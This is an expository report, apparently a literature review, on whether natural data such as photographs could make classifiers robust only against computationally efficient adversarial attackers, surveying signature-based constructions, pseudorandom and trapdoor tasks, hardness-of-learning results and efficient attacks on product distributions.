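# Whether natural data could make classifiers robust only against efficient attackers

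## Robustness against every attacker and against efficient attackers

A classifier is a program that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" to a photograph or "spam" to an email. Most classifiers learn their rule from labelled examples, and an attacker can often cause a wrong answer by changing the input very slightly. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example. Such attacks first appeared against spam filters and malware detectors, and later against systems that recognise images and speech, according to *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019). *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes them as still "relatively straightforward" to find for common types of classifier.

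The ambitious aim is to build a classifier for which no adversarial example exists. A weaker aim, suggested by cryptography, is to build one whose adversarial examples exist but are too hard for an efficient attacker to find. Theorists have built artificial tasks on which this weaker aim can be achieved. Nobody knows whether photographs, speech or text contain any structure that would also make it possible.

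In a toy task, the inputs are strings of 1,001 bits. Half are all zeros and have the label 0, and the other half are all ones and have the label 1. Suppose a learning algorithm sees some of these strings and learns the rule "report the first bit". The rule is always right on unaltered strings, but an attacker can fool it every time by flipping the first bit. The altered string is an adversarial example because it fools the rule but still clearly belongs to its original class, with only one of its 1,001 bits changed.

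The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make. For strips it is a number of flipped bits, called the Hamming distance. For images it is usually a cap, written ε, on the size of the change to the pixel values. Some budget is necessary, since replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would not reveal a flaw in the classifier. If the budget for the strips is 400 flips, a classifier that takes a majority vote over all 1,001 bits is safe, because overturning the vote takes 501 flips. This robustness is information-theoretic, meaning that no adversarial example exists within the budget, so no amount of computing helps the attacker.

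The careless first-bit rule can also be protected with digital signatures. The source of the strips holds a secret key and attaches to each strip a 300-bit signature that only the key's holder can produce and anyone can check. The classifier refuses to answer if the signature fails the check, and otherwise reports the first bit. Adversarial examples still exist. An attacker can make one by flipping a strip's first bit and attaching the correct signature for the altered strip, which takes at most 301 flips. With unlimited time, the attacker can find that signature by trying all 2³⁰⁰ possibilities. An efficient attacker, meaning one whose running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, cannot find it without breaking the signature scheme. Copying a signature from another strip doesn't help, because the source signs only the two uniform strips, and turning one into the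 other takes 1,001 flips. This property, where adversarial examples exist but no efficient attacker can find them, is called computational robustness.

For strips, the majority vote is the better defence, so there is no reason to use signatures. The weaker guarantee becomes interesting when nobody knows how to write down an equivalent of the majority vote, and photographs are the standard example. People seem to classify them robustly, with a low but nonzero error rate, so some robust rule presumably exists. Knowing that it exists isn't enough to write it as a program.

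### The security game

*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2020) defines computational robustness the way cryptographers define the security of a cipher, as a game that an attacker should almost never win. The other player, the challenger, simply follows the rules of the game.

1. The challenger draws labelled examples from the task's distribution and trains a classifier on them.
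2. The challenger draws one fresh test input and gives it to the attacker together with its correct label.
3. The attacker may try the classifier on any inputs and may draw more examples from the distribution. It then returns an input of its choice.
4. If the attacker returns the test input unchanged, it wins when the classifier gets that input wrong. If it returns something else, it wins only when the new input lies within the budget, the classifier's answer differs from the correct label, and the classifier did not reject.

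The last condition refers to the reject symbol, an extra output that signals tampering instead of giving a label. Rejecting a tampered input counts as a success for the classifier, but rejecting an untouched one counts as an error. If it didn't, a classifier that rejected every input would never fail.

The reject symbol has a drawback. In the signed version of the strip task, an attacker who flips only the first bit and leaves the old signature in place loses the game, but still prevents the classifier from giving an answer. This may be tolerable where a person can look at the rejected item, but Garg and colleagues point to a system reading traffic signs, which has to decide on the spot. They also give a second construction in which the classifier always answers. Among practical defences, the rough counterpart to the reject symbol is a detector that tries to spot manipulated inputs and turn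 them away.

The adversarial risk is the probability that the best attacker of a given class wins the game. It is the information-theoretic risk if the class contains every attacker who respects the budget, and the computational risk if the class contains only attackers below a certain size. Both risks are zero for the majority vote on strips and one for the unsigned first-bit rule. Only the signed first-bit rule shows a gap, with an information-theoretic risk of one and a computational risk of almost zero. Anyone hoping for computational robustness in real data has to look for a gap of this kind.

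A classifier is computationally robust with risk R if, for every polynomial s, attackers of size at most s(n) win with probability at most R(n) + negl(n). Here n is the length of the input, and negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in n. This definition describes what happens as n grows, but a photograph from a given camera has one fixed size. At a fixed size, limiting attackers to polynomial size excludes very little, because a large enough polynomial leaves room for exhaustive search. Garg and colleagues note this problem and allow a concrete version, the only one that can be meaningful for images, in which no attacker who takes fewer than s steps wins with probability above R.

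The claim can also be refuted. If training and sampling are efficient, anyone who can break the classifier can show it by playing the game and winning noticeably more often than R allows. No comparable test can confirm the claim, because a classifier that nobody has yet fooled may be computationally robust or may be vulnerable to an undiscovered attack.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) sorts defences into provable ones, which come with guarantees but often take too much computation to use, and empirical ones, which are practical to run but guarantee nothing. According to *Contract And Conquer* (2026), provable defences slow down the model's answers, limit its architecture and sometimes markedly reduce its performance. Computational robustness would also come with a guarantee, but that guarantee would rest on an unproved assumption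 about what is hard to compute, as guarantees in cryptography routinely do.

Theorists use different rules for when the attacker wins this game. Garg and colleagues compare the classifier's answer with the label of the original input. Others compare it with the true label of the altered input, and some also require that the alteration left the true label unchanged. For images and speech the three rules agree, because a small change does not alter the true label. They can disagree when the attacker can change the true label. In the smallest example in *Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (2022), the input is a single label bit with its signature. An unbounded attacker can flip the bit and forge a new signature, which produces a genuine member of the other class. If the classifier reads the new bit, the attacker wins under the first rule, but the classifier is correct under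 the second.

### What "hard" means in cryptography

Encryption with a short key is a familiar example of security that holds only against efficient attackers. Suppose two people share a 128-bit key and use it to encrypt a long letter. Whatever the cipher, an unbounded attacker can break the encryption by trying all 2¹²⁸ keys until the letter makes sense. An attacker with realistic computers can't complete that search, and most practical encryption depends on this limit.

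A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert on typical outputs. An example is the function that takes a key and returns the encryption of a fixed, publicly known message under that key. Computing it is easy, but inverting it means finding a key that produces the given ciphertext. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but cryptographers treat their existence as the field's minimal assumption because so many other cryptographic tools could exist only if one-way functions do.

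A digital signature shows that a message came from the holder of a secret key. The signer uses that key to sign messages and publishes a second key for checking signatures. An efficient attacker who has seen signatures on some messages still cannot produce a valid one for a new message. Signatures exist if one-way functions do. An unbounded attacker can forge them the same way it breaks encryption, by trying every candidate until one passes the public check.

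A string is pseudorandom if a rule produces it but no efficient test can tell it from coin flips. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long pseudorandom string. One way to encrypt a message with a short key is to use the key as the seed and combine the resulting string with the message bit by bit. An attacker with unlimited computing power can break this encryption, because a 128-bit seed can produce at most 2¹²⁸ strings, a tiny fraction of all long strings.

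Average-case hardness means that a problem is hard on typical instances drawn from some distribution. Worst-case hardness would not be enough for encryption, since a cipher could then resist attack for only a few keys. Average-case hardness is still weaker than the existence of a one-way function. Degwekar and colleagues explain that average-case hardness provides a way to generate hard puzzles, whereas a one-way function provides a way to generate hard puzzles together with their solutions, as when the sender picks the key first and then encrypts.

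### Hidden from the attacker, or hidden from the learner

These tools appear in two similar-sounding bodies of work with opposite implications. In the signed strips, the attacker needs a forged signature, which is hard to find, so the hardness helps the defender. But a structure that is hard to find can also be the pattern a robust classifier would need, in which case the learning algorithm fails to find it.

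The strips can show this as well if we keep the first bit as the label and replace the other 1,000. On strips with label 0, they are now coin flips; on strips with label 1, they are the output of a pseudorandom generator with a 500-bit seed. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) uses a task of essentially this form. A classifier with unlimited time can ignore the first bit and compare the rest with every string the generator could produce. Those strings are so sparse that a few dozen flips would not confuse it, so a robust classifier exists. By the definition of pseudorandomness, an efficient learner gets nothing out of the 1,000 bits and has to rely on the first one, which the attacker can flip without any forging or searching.

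The idea that limits on computing might explain the brittleness of real classifiers comes from *Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018). The paper lists four possible explanations: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computing, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The follow-up with pseudorandom strings added the case where a robust classifier exists but is too slow to run. All of these explanations concern what the defender can achieve. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) explicitly distinguish their question from this earlier work on barriers to finding robust classifiers. They ask whether classifiers can be robust when the attacker must be efficient.

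Confusing what is hard for the learner with what is hard for the attacker leads to reading evidence backwards. If someone showed that photographs contain a pattern no efficient algorithm can learn, it could well be bad news for the defender, even though it would sound like cryptography at work in nature. Degwekar and colleagues, who work on the learner's side, build the distinction into their definitions. They count a task as hard to classify robustly only if an efficient attacker can produce the damaging changes, because adversarial examples that exist but are too hard to find are "not an issue". A defender relying on computational robustness hopes for exactly the case that their definition sets aside as harmless.

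### Natural distributions

All the tasks so far are artificial, but the open question is about natural distributions, a term with no agreed definition. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn call the concept "fuzzy" and say there is no consensus on what a natural image distribution should look like. Garg and colleagues use "natural" in two senses within a few lines, first for textbook distributions such as the Gaussian, which theorists find natural to study, and then for images and voice. Degwekar and colleagues call naturalness "subjective", and they consider one of their own tasks, telling noisy codewords from random strings, more natural than the others because people had already studied it for other reasons.

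As a working definition, this report calls a distribution natural if the world and people produced its data without anyone intending to embed a key in it. Street photographs and ordinary prose qualify. A signed software update is real data but doesn't qualify, because someone added the signature to be checked. The definition isn't mathematical, so a theorem can cover photographs only by assuming they have some property, and whether they have it must be measured.

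Garg and colleagues argue that their signature-based task makes computational robustness a realistic hope for practical problems too, because a large input can be tampered with in exponentially many ways and efficient attackers may be unable to search them. Degwekar and colleagues, writing about patterns hidden from learners, would find it "very surprising" if one-way functions arose out of natural tasks on images. That doubt applies equally to the hope that anything in images is hidden from efficient attackers.

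## Mathematical constructions that plant hidden structure

The signed strips depend on a source that deliberately attaches signatures. Garg and colleagues extend this method to any classification task, including tasks whose existing classifier is easy to fool. Other theorists have planted patterns that efficient learners cannot find, in inputs that sometimes look like random noise. These constructions indicate what real data would have to contain for computational robustness to be plausible.

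### Signing the inputs of an existing task

The construction starts from an ordinary task and a classifier h that makes mistakes with probability α on unmodified inputs. An attacker can often fool h by flipping b bits. The new task keeps the old inputs and labels but attaches a signature to each input.

The obvious construction, which signs every input with one secret key and gives the classifier the matching public key, has two problems. First, the learner needs the public key in addition to the examples, but learners normally get only examples. A source that could pass on extra information could just as well pass on a robust classifier. Second, only the holder of the secret key can draw new examples, whereas the attacker in the security game may draw as many as it likes.

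Garg and colleagues avoid both problems by making new keys for every example. To produce one example, the source takes these steps:

1. It draws an input x and its label y from the original task.
2. It generates a fresh pair of keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking.
3. It signs x with the secret key, which gives a signature σ.
4. It encodes the public key in an error-correcting code, a redundant way of writing a message that lets a decoder recover it after a limited number of changes.
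5. It outputs x, σ and the encoded public key as one long string, with y as the label.

The classifier decodes the public key and uses it to check that σ is a valid signature on x. If the check fails, the classifier rejects. Otherwise it returns h(x). The input contains everything needed for the check, and anyone can run the five steps to generate more examples.

The construction uses an error-correcting code because fresh keys allow a new attack. An attacker could generate its own pair of keys, alter x, sign the altered version with its own secret key and replace the public key in the input with its own, and the signature would pass. With the code, the classifier reads a different key only if the attacker changes more of the encoded key than the decoder can repair.

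The main result, Theorem 8, compares two kinds of attacker. Let n be the length of the encoded key, e the fraction of errors the code can correct, and ℓ the length of the signature.

- Against efficient attackers who may flip up to e·n bits, the new classifier has risk at most α, up to a negligible term. It does no worse under attack than h does on untouched inputs.
- Against unbounded attackers who may flip b + ℓ bits, the new classifier has at least the risk that h has against b flips.

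The proof for efficient attackers shows that a successful attacker could be used to forge signatures. To forge a signature under a given public key, someone draws x from the original task, obtains one genuine signature on it, encodes the public key, and passes the assembled input to the attacker. The attacker returns an altered input containing some x′ and σ′. The key still decodes correctly because the attacker stayed within its budget, and σ′ is a valid signature on x′ because the classifier did not reject. If x′ is the same as x, the classifier returns h(x), which is wrong with probability α. If x′ differs from x, the attacker has produced a valid signature on a message that nobody signed, which the security of the signature scheme makes negligibly likely. The attacker therefore wins with probability at most α plus a negligible amount. Each key signs only one message, so the proof needs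 only a one-time signature scheme, which has to resist forgers who have seen a single signature.

An unbounded attacker can fool the classifier by making the b flips that fool h, then trying every string of length ℓ until one passes as a signature on the altered x. The attacker overwrites the old signature with that string, which takes at most ℓ flips, and leaves the key unchanged. The check succeeds and the classifier returns the wrong label.

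Made-up numbers illustrate the size of the gap. Suppose h misclassifies a 3,000-bit image x after 20 well-chosen bit flips. The signature has 256 bits, and the encoded key has 10,000 bits and can still be decoded after 500 errors. An unbounded attacker can make the 20 flips and then replace the signature, which takes at most 276 changes. About half the bits of the forged signature would match the old one by chance, so the attacker would typically need around 150 changes.

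An efficient attacker fails even with 500 changes. If it changes the image, it needs a signature it cannot forge, and if it changes the encoded key, the decoder repairs the damage. Substituting its own key would work, but that takes roughly 4,500 changes, because the encodings of two unrelated keys under a typical code differ in about 5,000 places and the attacker must get within 500 of its own key's encoding.

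The signature must be short so that the unbounded attacker can forge one within a small budget. In the general theorem, its length grows only as a power of the logarithm of n, while the efficient attacker's budget grows in proportion to n. Signatures this short require a stronger assumption than usual, that there are one-way functions that take exponential time to invert. Some hardness assumption is unavoidable, because a gap between what efficient and unbounded attackers can do itself implies that hard problems exist.

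Theorem 8 covers only one classifier, h, and the same task may have a better one. Someone who found a classifier that no attacker could fool could ignore the signatures. Garg and colleagues acknowledge this and note that human judgment is already a robust classifier for images. They therefore start from an original task that no efficient algorithm can learn robustly, of the kind described below. Every efficient learner then produces a classifier that an unbounded attacker can fool, but the signed classifier still resists efficient attackers.

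### A classifier that always has to answer

The recipe relies on the reject symbol. For settings where the classifier must give a label, Garg and colleagues build a different task with labels 0 and 1. Each input contains a message x and a public key, both encoded with an error-correcting code, followed by n copies of one short string. The string is a valid signature on x when the label is 1 and a random string that is not a valid signature when the label is 0. The classifier answers 1 if at least one copy is a valid signature on x and 0 otherwise.

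To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil every copy, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget. Turning a 0 into a 1 takes only one valid copy, but the attacker must forge a signature to get it. An efficient attacker therefore succeeds with negligible probability. An unbounded attacker can find the signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy with at most ℓ flips. This works on every input with label 0, which is half of them, so the information-theoretic risk is at least one half (Theorem 14), no better than random guessing.

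The drawback of this construction is that it no longer builds on an existing task. The label only indicates whether the signature is valid, and x has no other role.

The gap is also easy to remove by changing the classifier's rule. Theorem 14 holds for a classifier that answers 1 when at least one copy passes. Suppose there are 10,000 copies and the attacker may flip 500 bits. A classifier that answers 1 only when at least half of the copies pass is just as accurate on untouched inputs, and no attacker can fool it, however much computing power the attacker has, because 500 flips can alter at most 500 copies.

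### Structure that efficient learners cannot find

The next constructions hide a pattern from the learner, so they explain why classifiers are vulnerable but don't defend them. They are relevant to natural data because they show that hidden structure doesn't have to look like a signature.

In their first paper on the subject, Bubeck and colleagues hide the difference between two classes in a few directions of a high-dimensional space. A one-dimensional example shows the idea. Suppose distribution A puts half its probability at −1 and half at +1, while distribution B puts two thirds at 0 and one sixth at each of −√3 and +√3. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as does the standard Gaussian, so nobody can tell the three distributions apart from these averages alone. Yet every point of A is at least 0.7 away from every point of B.

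The general version uses more points, placed at the zeros of two consecutive Hermite polynomials, a family of polynomials tied to the bell curve. With m points for A and m + 1 for B, both distributions match the first 2m − 1 moments of the bell curve, but the distance between A's points and B's points shrinks to about 1/√m. Blurring every point into a narrow Gaussian then turns each distribution into a Gaussian mixture. Its density resembles a comb with a bell-shaped outline, and the teeth of A fall between the teeth of B.

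The classification task uses k secret perpendicular directions in d-dimensional space. Along each of them, inputs in class 0 follow comb A and inputs in class 1 follow comb B. In the remaining directions, both classes are Gaussian noise. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by checking which comb it fits along them. The distance between the combs along each direction is small, but over k directions the distances combine to about √(k/m), so the attacker has to move the input a long way.

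A learner who doesn't know the directions can find them from a number of examples proportional to d, given enough time to try an exponential number of candidate subspaces. The hardness result applies to learners in the statistical query model, who can't see individual examples and can only ask for averages of functions over the data. Each average can separate the planted data from pure noise for only a tiny fraction of the possible subspaces. The learner therefore needs a number of queries exponential in a power of d, even if each answer is correct to within an exponentially small error.

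So far the task is hard to learn even without an attacker. To make ordinary learning easy, Bubeck and colleagues add one coordinate that equals 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. A linear classifier using that coordinate makes no mistakes on unaltered inputs. An attacker who shifts the coordinate by ρ can erase this signal, and an efficient learner cannot find another.

How much Bubeck and colleagues' result proves depends on how many real algorithms the statistical query model covers. They count logistic regression, support vector machines and stochastic gradient descent among them. Daniely and Vardi (2021), in *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning*, accept that the model covers gradient descent but exclude stochastic gradient descent, the method that trains most neural networks, because it examines training points individually. Bubeck and colleagues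 believe that their task is hard for every efficient algorithm but say they cannot prove it.

The best possible classifier is also only modestly robust. It tolerates changes whose size grows more slowly than √(log d), while a typical input in d dimensions has length about √d. With a million dimensions, and ignoring constants, that is a change of less than 4 to an input of length 1,000.

### A secret that speeds up the classifier

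In their follow-up paper, Bubeck and colleagues replace the statistical query model with a standard cryptographic assumption. The pseudorandom strips in the previous section had a robust classifier, but it needed unlimited time to run. To get a fast one, they use a trapdoor generator, which is a pseudorandom generator with a secret that lets its holder tell the generator's output from truly random bits.

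Their example is the Blum–Blum–Shub generator, which works with remainders after division by N, the product of two large primes. It turns the seed into a starting number that is a perfect square in this arithmetic. It then repeatedly takes the square root that is itself a perfect square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. In a toy case with N = 77 and a starting number of 4, the successive roots are 9, 25, 16 and 4, so the output is 1, 1, 0, 0.

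Someone who knows the two prime factors can take these roots easily. Inputs in one class consist of a seed followed by the generator's output, so someone with the factors can recognise them by recomputing the output from the seed. Inputs in the other class are random bits. A learner that could tell the classes apart without the factors would refute the quadratic residuosity assumption, a long-standing conjecture that it is hard to recognise perfect squares modulo N. As in the hidden-subspace task, one extra bit reveals the label and makes non-robust learning easy.

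The paper concludes that the task has a classifier that is both efficient and maximally robust, meaning it tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs. Degwekar and colleagues found that no known classifier has both properties. The fully robust one relies on the same exhaustive comparison as in the strip task. The fast one uses the trapdoor, which works on untouched strings but fails once an attacker has flipped a few bits. To handle flipped bits, it has to guess which ones changed, undo the change and check again, repeating this for each guess. On a string of 1,000 bits, one flip requires 1,000 guesses, three flips about 166 million, and ten flips more than 10²³. The method is therefore efficient only if the number of flips stays fixed as the input grows. Whether any trapdoor can do better on this generator appears to depend on open questions in computational number theory.

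Degwekar and colleagues repair the construction with an error-correcting code and a pseudorandom function, a keyed rule F that assigns each string x a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the key. Each input starts with its label, followed by a joint encoding of x and a bit that equals F(x) if the label is 0 and differs from it if the label is 1. A learner can read the label off the first bit, but an attacker can overwrite it. A classifier with the key can still recover the label by decoding the rest and checking the bit against F(x), even after an attacker has flipped an eighth of the string. Without the key, a learner can do no better than guess once the first bit is overwritten. The construction assumes only that one-way functions exist.

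A variant replaces F with a function that no efficient program can compute better than chance. No key would help, so no efficient robust classifier exists.

They also give a task built on random linear codes, which are sets of strings that satisfy a list of parity equations. Inputs with label 0 are random members of the code, and inputs with label 1 are random members with every bit flipped. On untouched inputs, an efficient learner can find the equations with elementary algebra and generate new examples of both classes. If an attacker flips a small number of bits at random, the learner's problem becomes learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard.

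The attacker in this task flips only 10 bits of a 10,000-bit string. If whoever chose the code also planted a trapdoor in it, an efficient classifier can tolerate on the order of 100 flips, the square root of the string's length. A classifier with unbounded computation can tolerate about 1,000.

Random damage is enough for this attacker, so it doesn't search for a weakness. Learners could also fail this way on natural data. Every example might contain the robust pattern, but a little noise could be enough to keep learners from recovering it.

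### Ordinary-looking inputs

The hidden-subspace task is appealing partly because its inputs look unremarkable. Apart from the extra coordinate, both classes look like Gaussian noise in nearly every direction, and their low moments match those of a Gaussian in every direction. But the inputs are not exactly Gaussian, and projecting them onto a secret direction would reveal the comb.

Daniely and Vardi remove even that trace by hiding the structure in the labels. Their inputs can be fair coin flips or exact Gaussian noise, so studying the inputs alone cannot reveal it.

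Daniely and Vardi start from a local pseudorandom generator, in which each output bit depends on only a few bits of the seed. In Goldreich's design, every output bit has a public, randomly chosen list of k seed positions, and the same fixed rule combines the seed bits at those positions. Applebaum and Lovett suggested a rule that adds some of the bits and the majority vote of the others, modulo 2. To stretch a seed of n bits to n² bits, their conjecture requires at least 10 bits in the sum and at least 73 in the vote. A seed of 1,000 bits would then give a million output bits, each depending on 83 bits of the seed. Most of Daniely and Vardi's results assume only that some suitable rule exists, not this particular one.

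The generator leads directly to a learning problem in which each input encodes one list of positions and its label is the corresponding output bit. An efficient algorithm that could learn this task would break the generator, because it would let someone distinguish the generator's output from coin flips. They could train the algorithm on part of a long string and test it on the rest. The predictions would be mostly right if the generator produced the string and wrong about half the time if coin flips did.

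These encoded lists are peculiar strings, so the tester disguises them. The tester first draws inputs from an ordinary distribution, such as independent flips of a biased coin. If an input happens to have the form of an encoded list, the tester replaces it with a real list and its label. Every other input gets the label 1. The replacements leave the overall distribution of the learner's inputs unchanged.

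Using variants of this method, Daniely and Vardi show that no efficient algorithm can learn all depth-three neural networks on standard Gaussian inputs, even if the number of hidden neurons is a small power of the input length. They also show that no efficient algorithm can learn depth-three Boolean circuits on uniformly random input bits well enough to beat random guessing by any fixed margin.

These theorems involve no attacker or perturbation, and the labels come from a function with a secret seed built into it. They do not make it more likely that people label photographs by such a function, but they weaken the simple argument that data with ordinary statistics cannot contain hidden structure.

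Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, plant a secret that helps the attacker. They append a public key and an encryption of the bit 0 to each input of any classification task. They define the correct label as the original label if the encrypted bit is 0 and the opposite label if it is 1. Ordinary inputs always contain a 0, so their labels stay the same. The attacker replaces the encrypted 0 in an ordinary input with an encryption of a random bit, which anyone can make with the public key. No efficient classifier can decrypt the bit or detect the substitution, so any efficient classifier mislabels these inputs about half the time. The attacker has no perturbation budget and may submit any input.

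### What natural data would need

Photographs or speech could protect a classifier as signed inputs do only if the data contained a feature that served the same function as the signature. Judging by the constructions above, that feature would need the following properties.

1. The mark is short compared with the perturbation budget. In the worked example, an unbounded attacker can replace all 256 bits of the signature and still have flips to spare. If every forgery cost more flips than the budget allows, no attacker could succeed. The defender would be better off, but the robustness would be information-theoretic and hardness would have nothing to do with it.

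2. The mark depends on the whole content of the input. A signature on the top half of an image does nothing to protect the bottom half. A pattern that all cat pictures share, such as fur texture, also fails this test, because an attacker can copy it from one picture to another. The mark has to belong to one particular picture.

3. The classifier can check the mark quickly and without a secret. The pseudorandom strips lack this property: their robust pattern exists, but checking it takes exponential time. Garg and colleagues also write the checking procedure into the classifier by hand. For photographs nobody knows such a procedure, so a person or a learning algorithm would first have to discover it.

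4. An efficient attacker cannot forge the mark, even after seeing many samples. One-time signatures are enough for Garg and colleagues because each input comes with its own key. Photographs presumably have no fresh key for each picture, so one regularity would have to withstand an attacker who has studied millions of them. The attacker can also operate the source, since anyone can take a genuine photograph of a new scene. The mark would help only if an efficient attacker could not produce a genuine-looking picture that both lies within the budget of the target and fools the classifier.

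5. The mark survives harmless noise. In the basic recipe, a single flipped bit in x makes the signature invalid and the classifier rejects. Saving a photograph in a compressed format changes many of its pixel values slightly, so a classifier that strict would reject almost everything.

The second and fifth requirements are difficult to satisfy together. In the worked example, a check that accepted every change of up to 20 bits would also accept the 20 flips that fool h, so the mark would no longer protect anything.

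The construction without a reject symbol avoids this conflict by storing x in an error-correcting code. The decoder restores the message before the classifier uses it, so small changes to the content have no effect, however much computing power the attacker has. The attacker can then gain only by forging the mark. To work the same way, natural data would need to let a classifier reliably remove small changes to the content before using it. For images, removing small changes chosen by an attacker is already most of the original robustness problem.

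## Theorems about when structure can stay hidden

The constructions so far prove that adversarial examples can stay hidden in tasks designed for that purpose. Natural data, such as photographs, isn't designed that way, so theorems about whole classes of tasks are more useful for it. Some of these theorems identify data on which an efficient attacker always succeeds. Others show what else must be true if something is hidden from an attacker or a learner.

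### An efficient attack on independent coordinates

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody study inputs drawn from a product distribution, meaning that each of the n coordinates is drawn independently of the others. Examples include a row of coin flips and Gaussian noise. The attacker's budget is the number of coordinates it may change, and it can set each of these to any possible value. The classifier makes mistakes on some fraction μ of untouched inputs. The attacker wins if the classifier's label for the altered input differs from that input's true label.

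It was already known that a budget of about √n is enough for such mistakes to exist near almost every input. This follows from concentration of measure, a fact about high-dimensional probability. Suppose the input is 10,000 fair coin flips and the classifier is wrong whenever there are more than 5,050 heads, which happens about 16% of the time. Almost every input has between 4,850 and 5,150 heads, so changing about 200 flips is enough to reach a mistake. In this example the attacker knows to change tails to heads. In general, the set of mistakes has no simple description, and knowing that one is nearby doesn't help the attacker find it.

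Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker finds one efficiently by going through the coordinates in order. At each point it keeps an estimate of the chance that the finished input will be a mistake if all the remaining coordinates are drawn at random. It gets this estimate by drawing many random continuations and checking the classifier's answer on each. The estimate starts at μ. At each coordinate, the attacker does one of three things:

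1. If some value would raise the estimate by at least a threshold τ, it writes in that value.
2. If no value does that, but the value already there would lower the estimate noticeably, it writes in one that doesn't lower it. Such a value always exists, because the current estimate is an average over all the possible values.
3. In every other case it leaves the coordinate alone.

The estimate must end at 0 or 1, because nothing is random once the last coordinate is fixed. The coordinates that the attacker leaves alone move it up or down by small amounts that mostly cancel, typically adding up to no more than about τ√n over n coordinates. If τ is small compared with μ/√n, these movements are too small to bring the estimate from μ down to 0, so it almost always ends at 1. Each change the attacker makes raises the estimate by at least τ, and the estimate can't exceed 1, so the attacker makes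 around 1/τ changes, or √n/μ.

The precise bound on the average number of changes is (2/μ)·√(n·ln(2/(1−ρ))), where ρ is the error rate the attacker wants to reach. For a million coin flips, a classifier with 5% error and a target of 99%, this comes to about 92,000 changes, or 9% of the input. For a thousand flips the formula gives almost 3,000 changes, which is more than the number of flips, so the bound is trivial. It is also trivial for very accurate classifiers, since it exceeds n once μ falls to around 1/√n. In a follow-up written with Etesami, *Computational Concentration of Measure* (2019), the bound grows with the logarithm of 1/μ instead of 1/μ, which would reduce the 92,000 changes to several thousand. The follow-up also allows some coordinates to count for more than others.

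The theorem rules out hiding adversarial examples when the coordinates are independent, unless the classifier makes almost no mistakes or the budget is very small. The signed tasks do not contradict it, because a signature depends on the content it signs, so their coordinates are not independent.

### Why pixels and words fall outside the theorem

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and the next word in a sentence depends heavily on the words before it. This dependence breaks the attack. When coordinates are independent, the part of the input that the attacker has not reached yet is a fair random continuation, however the attacker has changed the earlier part. But the lower half of a photograph was produced together with the original upper half. If the attacker changes the upper half, the attacker's estimate describes lower halves that would fit the new one,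 while the actual lower half still fits the original.

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody extend their result to dependent data using a different kind of attack, which they call online tampering. Each new coordinate is drawn only after the attacker has settled the earlier ones, and it depends on their altered values. This suits protocols in which people send messages in turn. For text, it would be like changing one word while somebody is still writing and letting them carry on from the altered word. The attacker makes few changes, but the finished text may have little in common with what the person would otherwise have written. This doesn't fit an attacker who starts with a finished photograph, because the rest of the photograph can't be redrawn after each change. The follow-up has the same limitation despite its sharper bounds, because its attacker also settles one coordinate at a time based on the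 earlier ones.

An image generator doesn't necessarily get around the problem. Many generators start from a list of independent random numbers, so the attack could run on those numbers and change only a few of them. But each number can affect every pixel, so the resulting image need not look like the original.

The theorem also limits the attacker differently, letting it change a few coordinates by any amount instead of capping the change to each pixel. Garg and colleagues note that the question remains open for other distributions and other ways of measuring changes.

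The theorem does apply to photographs in one respect. The pixels within a photograph are not independent, but the examples in a training set are usually drawn independently. If each whole photograph counts as one coordinate, the same method becomes an attack on training. It replaces about √m of the m training examples with other correctly labelled ones, and the resulting classifier then fails on a photograph the attacker has chosen. This works if untampered training would already fail on that photograph with some constant probability. So whatever the data, limits on an attacker's computing do not in principle prevent this kind of tampering. In practice, the attacker has to estimate its chance of success by training classifiers on random completions of the training set. Estimating that chance to within 1/√m takes about m trials, and the attacker must do this for each of the m examples. For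 50,000 examples, a direct implementation would train billions of classifiers.

### From a gap between attackers to hard puzzles

Outside product distributions, no theorem of this kind settles whether adversarial examples can be hidden. In Theorem 18, Garg and colleagues instead show what would follow if adversarial examples could be hidden. They assume that a learning algorithm produces classifiers that efficient attackers fool with probability at most α and unbounded attackers fool with probability at least β, where β is noticeably larger. They also assume that an efficient program can generate labelled examples and that it is easy to check whether two inputs are within the budget. They then derive a source of puzzles that almost always have a solution which no efficient algorithm can find.

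The puzzles are Boolean formulas. A formula such as "(a or b) and not a" is satisfiable if some choice of true and false makes it true, and here a = false, b = true does so. Satisfiability is the standard example of a problem whose solutions are easy to check but apparently hard to find. The proof turns an attack on a classifier into such a formula:

1. Draw training examples, train a classifier h, and draw a fresh input x with label y.
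2. Write down a formula that is true exactly when its variables describe an input x′ within the budget of x for which h(x′) differs from y. A standard result, the Cook–Levin theorem, makes this possible for any check that a computer can run quickly. The formula has variables for the bits of x′ and for every intermediate step of the computation.
3. Output the formula.

Each solution to the formula is an adversarial example, so the formula has a solution with probability at least β, but efficient algorithms find one with probability at most α. This is a weak kind of hard puzzle, since some instances have no solution and some are easy.

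To strengthen it, Garg and colleagues combine many formulas into one. With α = 5%, β = 95% and n = 1,000, their construction bundles about 1,235 formulas and requires solutions to at least half of them. On average about 1,170 have solutions, so almost every bundle can be solved. An efficient algorithm can solve about 60 on average, so it should fail, but the average doesn't prove this because the algorithm might solve every formula in one bundle out of twenty and none in the others.

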